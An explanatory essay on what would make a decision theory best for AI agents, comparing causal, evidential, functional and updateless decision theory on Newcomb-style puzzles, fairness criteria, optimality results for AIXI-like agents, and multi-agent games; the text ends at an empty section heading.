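# What would make a decision theory the best one for AI agents, and must it work for many agents at once?

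## The question, and the decision and game theory it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Most of the field developed with humans in mind. Since about 2009, a small group of researchers, many of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or the discussion site LessWrong, has looked for a decision theory that would suit advanced AI. AI programs can face situations that people rarely do. A program can run in many copies at once, and another program may be able to predict what it will do by reading its code.

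By 2010, members of the site LessWrong had proposed several new decision theories, mostly because they thought the standard one gave wrong answers on a few well-known puzzles. That year, a user writing as bentarm posted *How can we compare decision theories?*, which closes with the question "What exactly do we mean by a “better” decision theory?" Bentarm suspected that "better" makes sense only relative to some class of problems, and that nobody had said which class they cared about.

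The question also involves two fields that textbooks usually separate. Decision theory covers the choices of a single agent, and game theory covers the choices of several agents who interact. The *Decision Theory FAQ* on LessWrong, for instance, leaves game theory out of its scope. An AI agent that deals with other AI agents falls under both fields. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) claim in *Functional Decision Theory* that their theory works equally well for one agent or many. Judging such a claim requires some vocabulary from each field.

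### Four theories of choice

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes more. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent does *a*:

EU(*a*) = P(*o*₁ if *a*) × U(*o*₁) + P(*o*₂ if *a*) × U(*o*₂) + …

Under all four theories below, an agent should maximise expected utility. The theories differ on what else the agent should imagine changing when it imagines acting differently.

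Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. It imagines a different action and that action's effects, and holds the rest of the world fixed, including the whole past. Most professional decision theorists favour CDT, according to Rob Bensinger's notes to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

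Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, treating the act itself as evidence about the outcome. The probability of an outcome if the agent does *a* is the ordinary conditional probability of that outcome given *a*. An act can therefore have high expected utility because it is a sign of something good, even if it does nothing to cause it.

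Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and nobody would imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. Likewise, an FDT agent assumes that if its own output were different, the output of any accurate model of it would be different too. But its procedure has only one output for a given input, so to consider a different choice, the agent has to reason about what would follow if a mathematical fact were false. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

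Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that was best according to its prior. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and a prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before observing anything. Wei Dai introduced UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) by considering an AI that has its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y.

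The boundary between FDT and UDT is blurry. Bensinger describes FDT as an umbrella term for UDT-like approaches, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that in their preferred version of FDT the agent compares policies, as in UDT. But the two names stand for separable ideas. FDT concerns which things vary with the agent's choice, and UDT concerns whether the agent should choose from its standpoint before or after its observations.

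### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published this puzzle in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

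Let dollars stand for utility, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and suppose the predictor is 99% accurate whichever way the agent chooses. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change the contents of the box. If *p* is its probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, for every value of *p*. So the agent takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so CDT agents typically get $1,000.

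An EDT agent conditions on the act. Given that it one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. Given that it two-boxes, the box is 1% likely to be full, for an expected $10,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000. The agent therefore one-boxes, and at these stakes it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

An FDT agent arrives at the same two sums by different reasoning. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure, so when the agent imagines the procedure yielding "one-box", it imagines the model yielding "one-box" as well. A UDT agent has nothing to observe before it chooses, so its policy amounts to a single act. Under its prior, the one-boxing policy is again worth $990,000 and the two-boxing policy $11,000.

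Abram Demski of MIRI argues in the exchange that, contrary to the textbook account, an EDT agent may learn to two-box when the predictor is imperfect. If the agent can already predict its own action at least as well as the predictor can, taking that action gives it no further evidence about what is in the box, so it two-boxes for the extra $1,000. If the predictor knows the agent's action better than the agent does, the action still provides evidence about the box, and the agent one-boxes.

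### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

Now replace the predictor with a psychological twin. Two agents who reason in the same way, and know it, sit in separate rooms. Each chooses to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are again those of Yudkowsky and Soares, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
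| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons that its choice has no effect on the twin and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. It defects, the twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence that the twin cooperates, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and cooperates. An FDT agent treats the two choices as outputs of the same procedure, so it considers only the two outcomes in which the choices match, and it cooperates. A UDT agent also cooperates if its prior includes the fact that the twin follows the same policy.

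The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The twin's choice determines whether the agent gets the million, and the agent's own choice determines whether it also gets a sure thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing this in 1979.

On both puzzles CDT stands alone against the other three, which could leave the impression that those three are one theory. Other cases separate them. In the smoking lesion problem a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. On the standard reading an EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke: the lesion is no effect of the choice, and it contains no model of the agent's reasoning either. (Some defenders of EDT reply that the agent can already feel the craving, after which smoking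 tells it nothing new. This is the same move as Demski's, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that such a version of EDT also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

A version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent shows what policies add. The predictor now fills the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An EDT agent that sees two full boxes takes both, since it already knows what they contain and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw anything. With a 99% reliable predictor, the policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full is worth about $990,000, and the policy of always taking everything is worth $11,000, so the UDT agent leaves the $1,000. FDT agents do the same, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge with some care because many readers find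 it absurd.

### Games between strangers

In game theory a game consists of a set of players, the policies open to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of policies. The combination that the players end up following, with its payoffs, is their joint play. Here is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with small numbers, played once by two strangers whose choices have nothing to do with each other:

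| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a policy that does at least as well as any other, given what the other players do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore Row's best response to either choice, and by symmetry Column's too. All four theories recommend defecting if the agent believes that the stranger's choice is unrelated to its own.

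A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no player can be made better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would do better under mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each. The other three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, even the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing, because the criterion doesn't consider how payoffs are divided.

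In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal gives each player an instruction, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. The usual example is a traffic light, which signals one driver to go and the other to stop. No such signal can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A player told to cooperate gains 2 points by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 point if the other defects, so players will follow only an instruction to defect.

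Some games have no equilibrium in which each player simply picks an action. A commenter under bentarm's post gave the example of paper-scissors-stone. Suppose a scientist watches an opponent for 100 rounds and counts 35 papers, 32 stones and 33 scissors. Scissors is the best play against that record, with 35 wins and 32 losses, while paper and stone both lose more often than they win. The scientist therefore plays scissors every time, which works until the opponent notices and switches to stone. At least one player can gain by switching unless both choose each of the three actions with equal probability. A policy that randomises over actions in this way is called a mixed strategy.

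### Two standards and three questions

The scientist's advice was sound about the record but bad about the opponent. A similar difference separates the two standards people use to judge whether one decision theory is better than another. By one standard, the better theory is the one whose followers get more expected utility in a fixed environment, meaning one whose behaviour does not depend on how the agent reasons. By the rival standard, the better theory is the one that produces good joint play when several agents following such theories meet.

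Newcomb's predictor counts as part of a fixed environment in this sense. She responds to what the agent will do by one unchanging rule, whatever the reasoning behind the choice (problems whose payoffs don't depend on that reasoning are often called fair). One can therefore work out which policy is best against her. An opponent who runs her own decision theory, and adjusts to what she expects of the agent, is not fixed in this way. The standard of good joint play is also ambiguous, since "good" could mean an equilibrium or a Pareto-optimal outcome, and in the prisoner's dilemma no outcome is both.

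Behind the choice of standard there are three practical questions, which writers on the subject often run together.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the rational choice for a single agent facing two transparent boxes is to take both, because this is certain to bring $1,000 more than taking only one. He grants that nearly everyone who takes one box, irrationally in his view, gets $1 million, but he doesn't consider this an objection.

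A designer who finishes a program before the prediction is made can affect that prediction, unlike an agent who chooses afterwards, because the program's disposition will cause it. Even a designer who reasons by CDT therefore builds a one-boxer, since its expected payoff is $990,000 and a two-boxer's is $11,000. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can bind themselves to one-boxing in advance should do so, but he adds that a bound agent is only carrying out a plan and no longer deciding anything. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation of commitment from decision. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed.

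The dispute continues in 2026. A commenter on Elias Schmied's blog proposed that the rational algorithm to choose need not output the rational act, and compared this to the dispute in ethics over whether to judge individual acts or the rules people follow. Schmied replied that proponents of FDT and UDT make the stranger claim that the seemingly irrational act is itself correct, and said he agrees with them. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) suggests moving the issue out of decision theory and treating it as cooperation with one's past self.

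We can judge a decision theory by whether a group would want all its members to follow it. This test uses the supposition of general adoption, that every agent in the interaction follows the theory being judged. If the two strangers with the small matrix could choose one rule for both, they would choose cooperation, which gives each of them 3, over defection, which gives each of them 1. This does not settle what either stranger should do when choosing alone, since Row still gets 5 by defecting if Column cooperates.

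Whether the designer should choose a cooperator or a defector depends on which opponents the program will face. A defector earns more than a cooperator among cooperative strangers who cannot inspect it. A cooperator does better if the program will mostly play against its own copies, because the designer is then in effect choosing both players' moves. To conclude that one agent should cooperate because all gain if all cooperate, we need a further premise that links its choice to the others' choices. The twin case includes this link by assumption, but for strangers it needs an argument.

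## Why no decision theory wins on every problem

In *How can we compare decision theories?*, bentarm gave a reason to suspect that calling one decision theory "better" than another makes sense only relative to a class of problems. The argument starts from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players play the same prisoner's dilemma many times and can respond to each other's earlier moves. No strategy for this game is best against every opponent, and bentarm asked whether one could similarly prove that no decision theory is best on every problem.

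In a ten-round match with the strangers' payoffs from above (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, otherwise 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator), one possible opponent, Always Defect, defects in every round. Another, Grim, cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Against Always Defect, defecting every time scores 10 points, the most possible, while a player who opens with cooperation gets at most 9. Against Grim, a player who always cooperates scores 30, while one who opens with defection gets 5 in that round and at most 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of at most 14. Every strategy has to open with one move or the other, so every strategy scores less than the maximum possible against at least one of these opponents.

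### A losing problem for every theory

bentarm applies this to decision theories using Omega, the LessWrong community's stock character for a near-perfect predictor. Omega offers an agent a choice between two envelopes. The right one always contains $1,000. The left one is empty if the agent uses theory A to choose, and contains $1 billion otherwise. An agent that follows A can't get more than $1,000, while an agent that follows almost any other theory takes the left envelope and gets $1 billion. A can be any theory, so every theory has a problem on which it does worse than nearly all its rivals.

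Some readers will feel that Omega is cheating by looking at the agent's source code, so Bentarm offers another version in which Omega looks only at a choice. If two theories really differ, their followers act differently in some problem. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an FDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both. Omega simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem, then lets the real agent take one of two envelopes. The left envelope contains $1,000,000 if the simulated agent took both boxes, and is empty otherwise. The right envelope contains $1,000. The CDT agent gets the million and the FDT agent gets $1,000, assuming that the simulated agent didn't know about the envelopes. If Omega pays for one-boxing instead, the FDT agent wins.

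This version proves a little less, since A loses only to B and to theories that agree with B about the simulated problem, but it is still enough for bentarm's conclusion. Bentarm supposed that the right class of problems was the ones we are likely to meet in the real world, but knew of no good way to define that class precisely.

The same construction appeared sixteen years later in the discussion of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Someone objected that FDT's followers would be worse off if a government tortured everyone who believed in it. A commenter replied that one can invent such a world for any theory, which is why people call these problems unfair.

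### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory can outperform all others in every setting. One of their examples is a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 only to agents she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem. But they don't think such cases show which theory is better for making decisions, and they propose comparing theories only on what they call fair problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Both of bentarm's envelope problems are unfair by this definition, since one bases the payoff on the agent's procedure and the other bases it on behaviour in a different dilemma.

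Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT across fair problems. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem on which FDT loses to a rival, but they offer no proof that none exists. They say only that, if somebody can formalise fairness, there may be a general-purpose theory that matches or beats all rivals on fair problems.

Much then depends on whether Newcomb's problem is fair. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978, and Lewis in 1981, that such problems unfairly punish rational behaviour. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, argued in 1999 that the predictor rewards irrationality. As Yudkowsky and Soares summarise the argument, refraining from smoking in the smoking lesion problem is clearly irrational because it can't remove the lesion, and one-boxing is likewise irrational because it can't put money in the box. On this view, if the predictor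 chooses to enrich people with irrational dispositions, we shouldn't think less of those who miss out.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. It does badly on almost every problem, but very well with a predictor who pays exactly those who follow it. They argue that Newcomb's problem is different because its predictor doesn't care how agents reach their decisions. A CDT agent could also get the million if it would predictably take one box. They add that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a theory already known to be bad succeeds, but using it against one-boxing begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is rational.

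One argument against the analogy between Newcomb's problem and smoking uses a thought experiment in which a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. The first is to take one box, and it takes effect before the prediction. The second is to refrain from smoking, and it takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent would commit to one-boxing, just as a CDT designer would build a one-boxer, but it would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that does nothing for survival. So the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still insist that the difference disappears once the predictor has left.

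A footnote in the same paper contains a harder case for the definition of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The options are a red button and a green button, and the copy presses green. A CDT agent can press red and escape punishment, but the FDT agent presses whatever its copy presses, so it always loses. The payoff depends only on which button a player presses, not on how the player decided. Taken literally, the problem meets the definition of fairness, and FDT loses on it.

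Yudkowsky and Soares regard this game as unfair to Fiona and would compare her result with Carl's in a different game, "act differently from Carl". But they admit they know of no principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another, and they don't know whether a counterpart always exists. Until someone works this out, nobody can prove or refute the claim that FDT does best on fair problems.

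Every agent does face a predictor of itself in Death in Damascus, where Death perfectly predicts where the agent will be tomorrow and goes there. Staying in Damascus is free, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. The agent dies either way, so an FDT agent stays and saves the money. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, so it would rather flee if it expects to stay, and rather stay if it expects to flee. Under a procedure Joyce proposed to settle this, it flees with probability 49.95%, wasting $1,000 about half the time.

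Yudkowsky and Soares then let the agent pay $1 for a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and tossing the coin would give it a 50% chance of surviving. The CDT agent declines, because it already chooses as though its chance of survival were at least 50%. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents further counterexamples to CDT and EDT. In one of them, the best action is causally dominated, meaning that, according to CDT, another action is better whatever the state of the world.

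### Why aren't you rich?

The most popular argument for one-boxing is the taunt "If two-boxers are so rational, why aren't they rich?" Richard Chappell (2010), in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, quotes Yudkowsky's version, in which Irene takes one box and Rachel takes both. Rachel could reasonably envy Irene's genes if Omega rewarded people for their genes, but in Newcomb's problem she envies Irene "her choice, and only her choice", whatever reasoning led to it. Rachel was free to make that choice herself, so Yudkowsky thinks something must be wrong with a standard of rationality that leaves her wishing she had.

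Wolfgang Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that who does better depends on how we compare them. Take the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and suppose 1,000 people always take one box while another 1,000 always take both:

| | Saw the million | Saw an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $0 each | $990,000 |
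| **Takes both boxes** | 10 people, $1,001,000 each | 990 people, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Among people who saw the same thing, two-boxers are always $1,000 better off than one-boxers. But one-boxers are far richer on average, because most of them saw the million. Both comparisons are correct, but the taunt that two-boxers are poorer relies on the overall average, while Schwarz prefers to compare people who saw the same thing.

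A reader objected in 2019 that the situations in which CDT agents do better are impossible with a perfect predictor and rare with an imperfect one. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind, and he granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thought a somewhat better test was which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally win by that test, though he admitted he could not prove it was the right one.

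A third way to group people favours EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's XOR blackmail problem, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner will refuse. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is proof that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't remove termites.

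Suppose one house in ten has termites. Of 1,000 payers, 900 get the letter and lose $1,000 each, while the other 100 get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each to termites, for an average loss of $100,900. Of 1,000 refusers, only the 100 with termites get the letter, and the average loss is $100,000, so refusers do better overall. But among people who get the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each, so a payer could argue that paying is better because payers end up richer. Defenders of CDT and FDT both think this argument is silly. They therefore can't treat the wealth of people who face a given choice as decisive in itself, and have to say which comparison counts and why.

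Schwarz raises the same problem for "fair", because an outcome can depend on behaviour in different senses. It can depend evidentially, meaning that behaviour is a sign of the outcome, and in that sense EDT will often do better. It can also depend counterfactually, meaning that the outcome would have been different if the agent had acted differently. Defenders of CDT accept this second sense, but they deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run on many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. He knows of no criterion, independent of the dispute, by which FDT always wins.

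Schwarz offers Procreation as a case in which an FDT agent does worse than a CDT agent. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he has children, and he lives a worse life than a CDT agent would. A reader objected in 2022 that the two agents don't face the same problem, because the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, and the FDT agent between a bad life and none. The objection seems reasonable, but defenders of CDT can make the same one about Newcomb's problem, where the boxes usually hold a total of $1,001,000 for a one-boxer and $1,000 for a two-boxer.

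Specifying the numbers resolves some of the disagreement. Schwarz considers it insane to refuse a blackmailer who wants $1 to keep a ruinous secret, even if she is very good at predicting who will pay. A commenter called James replied that an FDT agent does pay when the demand is small enough, given how often the blackmailer threatens people regardless of her prediction. Suppose exposure costs $100,000, and she threatens everyone who would pay and a fraction *q* of those who would refuse. Payers lose $1 and refusers lose an average of *q* × $100,000, so refusing is better only if *q* is below 1 in 100,000. James is right that the blackmailer's fallibility matters, but an FDT agent still refuses when she is reliable enough, as Schwarz says.

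James also suggested that we treat thought experiments like unit tests, the automatic checks that programmers run on software. We write the theory as a program that takes in a problem and produces a strategy, and the problem as a program that takes in a strategy and produces a score. A theory passes if its strategy gets the highest score. James claimed that FDT passes every test and its rivals don't. Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that he thinks FDT fails all the tests in his post. Writing a problem as a program does force people to state how agents come to face it, which verbal descriptions often leave out. But the scoring program has to contain one of the comparisons above, so we can't use it to choose between them.

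### Bomb, and optimality by one's own prior

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) makes the same point with a harsher case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb, and whoever takes Left will burn to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she simulated the agent and predicted that it would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note explaining all this. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its reputation doesn't matter.

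An FDT agent takes Left. It reasons that if its procedure yielded "Left", the simulation would have yielded "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill considers this absurd. He proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which states that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one that brings the most utility.

Abram Demski replied in a comment on the post that we should judge the agent's policy from its point of view before it saw the bomb. An agent who always takes Left burns only if the predictor errs, and otherwise saves $100. By that standard, Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski also argued that every decision problem should specify how agents get into it, which he calls its construction, and that we should score agents on the construction as a whole. Another commenter noticed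 that Bomb as written doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb.

MacAskill complains more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares use "utility achieved" in several senses. Sometimes they mean what agents get on average if they face a dilemma repeatedly, sometimes what agents get in practice, and sometimes what agents would have got in other worlds. If theories are judged by expected utility, each side already believes that its own theory does best in the standard cases, so pointing to those cases doesn't settle the dispute.

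Demski replied that UDT, at least, has a clear standard: its followers get the highest expected utility according to their own prior. MacAskill thought this was plainly wrong. He gave the example of an agent whose prior favours avocado sandwiches over hummus, but which has since tasted both and found that it prefers hummus. He argued that, judged by the prior, the agent should still order avocado. Demski answered that this overlooks UDT's use of the prior to judge policies, which can take into account what the agent has tasted. If the prior gives avocado a 70% chance of being the favourite, a policy of always ordering avocado gets the favourite 70% of the time, while a policy of ordering whichever tasted better gets it every time. The second policy therefore has higher expected utility according to the prior, and an agent following it orders hummus.

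That answers the sandwich objection to the standard, but it gives a defender of CDT no reason why the agent in Bomb should care about a prior it knows is out of date. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* describes the two sides as being at an impasse.

### Averaging over problems

Another approach averages a theory's performance over all problems, weighted by how likely an agent is to face each, instead of looking for the right class of problems. MacAskill thinks that asking which theory an agent should run amounts to asking which has the best average, and that the answer depends on what the world is like. For example, he would hope that his child didn't follow FDT if people burned its followers at the stake.

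In Newcomb's problem, FDT beats CDT by $979,000 on average. In the envelope problem that rewards simulated two-boxers, CDT beats FDT by $999,000. If these were the only two problems, FDT would do better on average as long as the envelope problem made up less than about 49.5% of cases. Averaging can therefore rank the two theories, but only once someone specifies how much weight each problem gets.

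One might hope that with a large enough class of problems and a sufficiently neutral set of weights, the details would stop mattering. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for a famous attempt of this kind they matter enormously. In their setting an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its value in an environment is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy π is the weighted sum of its values across all computable environments:

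Υ(π) = *w*₁*V*₁(π) + *w*₂*V*₂(π) + …

The weights form a universal prior, which gives every computable environment some positive weight. Environments produced by shorter programs usually get more weight. A program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, maximises expected reward under such a prior, so it has the highest possible intelligence when measured with the same weights.

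For pure prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that nothing similar holds for an agent that acts. Their proof starts with any computable policy π, however bad, and defines a "hell" environment. Hell behaves just like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. They then build a new prior that gives hell weight ½ and the ordinary mixture weight ε/2, for some small ε.

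If ε is 0.01, the agent starts out about 99% confident that it lives in the hell environment. Following π never reduces this confidence, because both hypotheses then predict the same observations. Departing from π yields no reward in the hell environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. The agent therefore sticks to π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With it, AIXI could keep predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing, because it expects almost no reward from trying anything else.

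This makes the intelligence ranking almost arbitrary. Whichever prior we use for scoring, there is a version of AIXI with another universal prior that scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a universal prior by which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter consider the priors in their proofs unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that short programs can translate between the machine that defines the prior and some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

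Dropping the weights and requiring only Pareto optimality doesn't help. Leike and Hutter call a policy Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Environments here take the place of the players in game theory. They proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two policies must act differently at some point. We can then build an environment that leads up to that point and gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does, and 0 forever to any other agent. The rival does worse than π in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well as π in all of them.

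This is bentarm's argument as a theorem, except that the new environment rewards only actions, and nobody in it inspects source code or simulates another dilemma. Requiring payoffs to depend on behaviour is therefore not enough for one policy to dominate the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares escape the theorem by also requiring the agent's beliefs to be accurate, since an agent that knew which environment it was in would take the rewarded action. Demski's standard for UDT does not include this requirement, so it does not escape the theorem. AIXI is also optimal by its own prior, but it can perform terribly if that prior is bad enough.

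Leike and Hutter found one standard in the literature that is neither trivial nor dependent on the prior. It requires the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value to shrink to zero over time. An agent called BayesExp meets this standard by exploring more than AIXI does. But an agent can also meet it by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, and BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it predicts will very likely be harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter list finding good optimality criteria for general agents as an open question.

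### Imposing one theory on a whole population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, tries to settle how to measure success before comparing any theories. He complains that writers on both sides declare winners without defining what it means to perform well. For example, Joyce says he is "convinced" that CDT gets Newcomb's problem right, while Levinstein and Soares assert that it gets the problem wrong.

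Sjölander takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could make everyone follow one decision theory, say through education. He scores a theory *d* by E(U(*d*)), the average utility in the population if everyone were made to follow *d*. He calculates this in a causal model where each variable is a function of its causes and a random term. An agent is one draw of all the random terms. The theory an agent follows and its beliefs about the world are separate variables.

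He also introduces personal decision theory (PDT), under which an agent picks the act that is best for itself. Under CDT, as he defines it, an agent picks the act with the best average effect in the population. Suppose smoking would give 60% of people a benefit worth 1, and not smoking would give the other 40% the same benefit. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT, only the 60% who benefit from smoking smoke, and average utility is 1.

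Sjölander proves that PDT does at least as well as any other theory by his measure, assuming that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses and that an agent's theory affects its utility only through the act it chooses. Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT. The result for PDT is less impressive than it sounds, because a PDT agent with correct beliefs knows exactly what utility each act would give it and can simply choose the best one.

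The assumption that theories matter only through acts amounts to a formal version of fairness. It rules out bentarm's envelopes, and it also rules out Newcomb's problem if the predictor's forecast depends on which theory the agent follows, because the theory then affects the contents of the box as well as the act. Newcomb's problem then counts as unfair, as defenders of CDT wanted, and Sjölander's optimality theorem doesn't apply to it.

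He therefore works out Newcomb's problem directly. Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. CDT and PDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the difference that the theory makes to the forecast: the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability if everyone follows EDT. Switching the population from EDT to CDT gains *x* per person and loses *z* × Δ, so

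CDT does better than EDT if and only if Δ < *x*/*z*.

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT wins when Δ exceeds 0.001. If the predictor responds to the agent's disposition and is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98 and EDT wins easily. But a predictor can be accurate without responding to the agent's theory. MacAskill imagines one who knows that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and who predicts from nationality alone. Teaching everyone EDT would not change her predictions, so Δ is 0 and CDT wins by $1,000. Sjölander names no winner for Newcomb's problem in general, because the usual description doesn't specify how large Δ is.

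He adds that a theory on which agents should randomise can beat both. Suppose the predictor expects two-boxing only from agents who are more likely than not to do it. An agent who takes both boxes exactly half the time always finds the million and collects an extra $500 on average.

Although the measure concerns a theory imposed on everyone, Sjölander states that the agents act independently of each other, and he leaves interaction between them to future research. Each agent's utility depends on its own draw of the random terms and not on what other agents do, so it would get the same utility if it alone adopted the theory. In the prisoner's dilemma between strangers, by contrast, agents do well if everyone adopts a rule of cooperation, but a lone adopter among defectors gets nothing.

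## Whether other agents are just part of the environment

Sjölander's agents never meet an opponent who reacts to them. The scientist in the 2010 commenter's story about paper-scissors-stone does. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. With 35% paper, 32% stone and 33% scissors on record, he expects these scores per round:

- scissors: 0.35 − 0.32 = +0.03
- paper: 0.32 − 0.33 = −0.01
- stone: 0.33 − 0.35 = −0.02

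Once the opponent switches to stone, scissors loses a full point every round, so the scientist loses in three rounds the three points that took about 100 rounds to win.

In the commenter's story the player also consults a statistician, who has no data and gives each of the opponent's plays a probability of one third. This makes all three of the player's options equally good, so he has no objection to scissors. The two consultants assume different probabilities, but both maximise the expected score against them, and neither considers how the opponent will react to the advice.

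It is hard for the player to hide its strategy for more than one round. The commenter pointed out that cryptographers don't need to hide their encryption method, only the key. Similarly, a player can reveal how likely it is to pick paper, stone or scissors, as long as nobody sees its next play in advance. The player then has to find probabilities that are safe to reveal.

### Maximising and finding a fixed point

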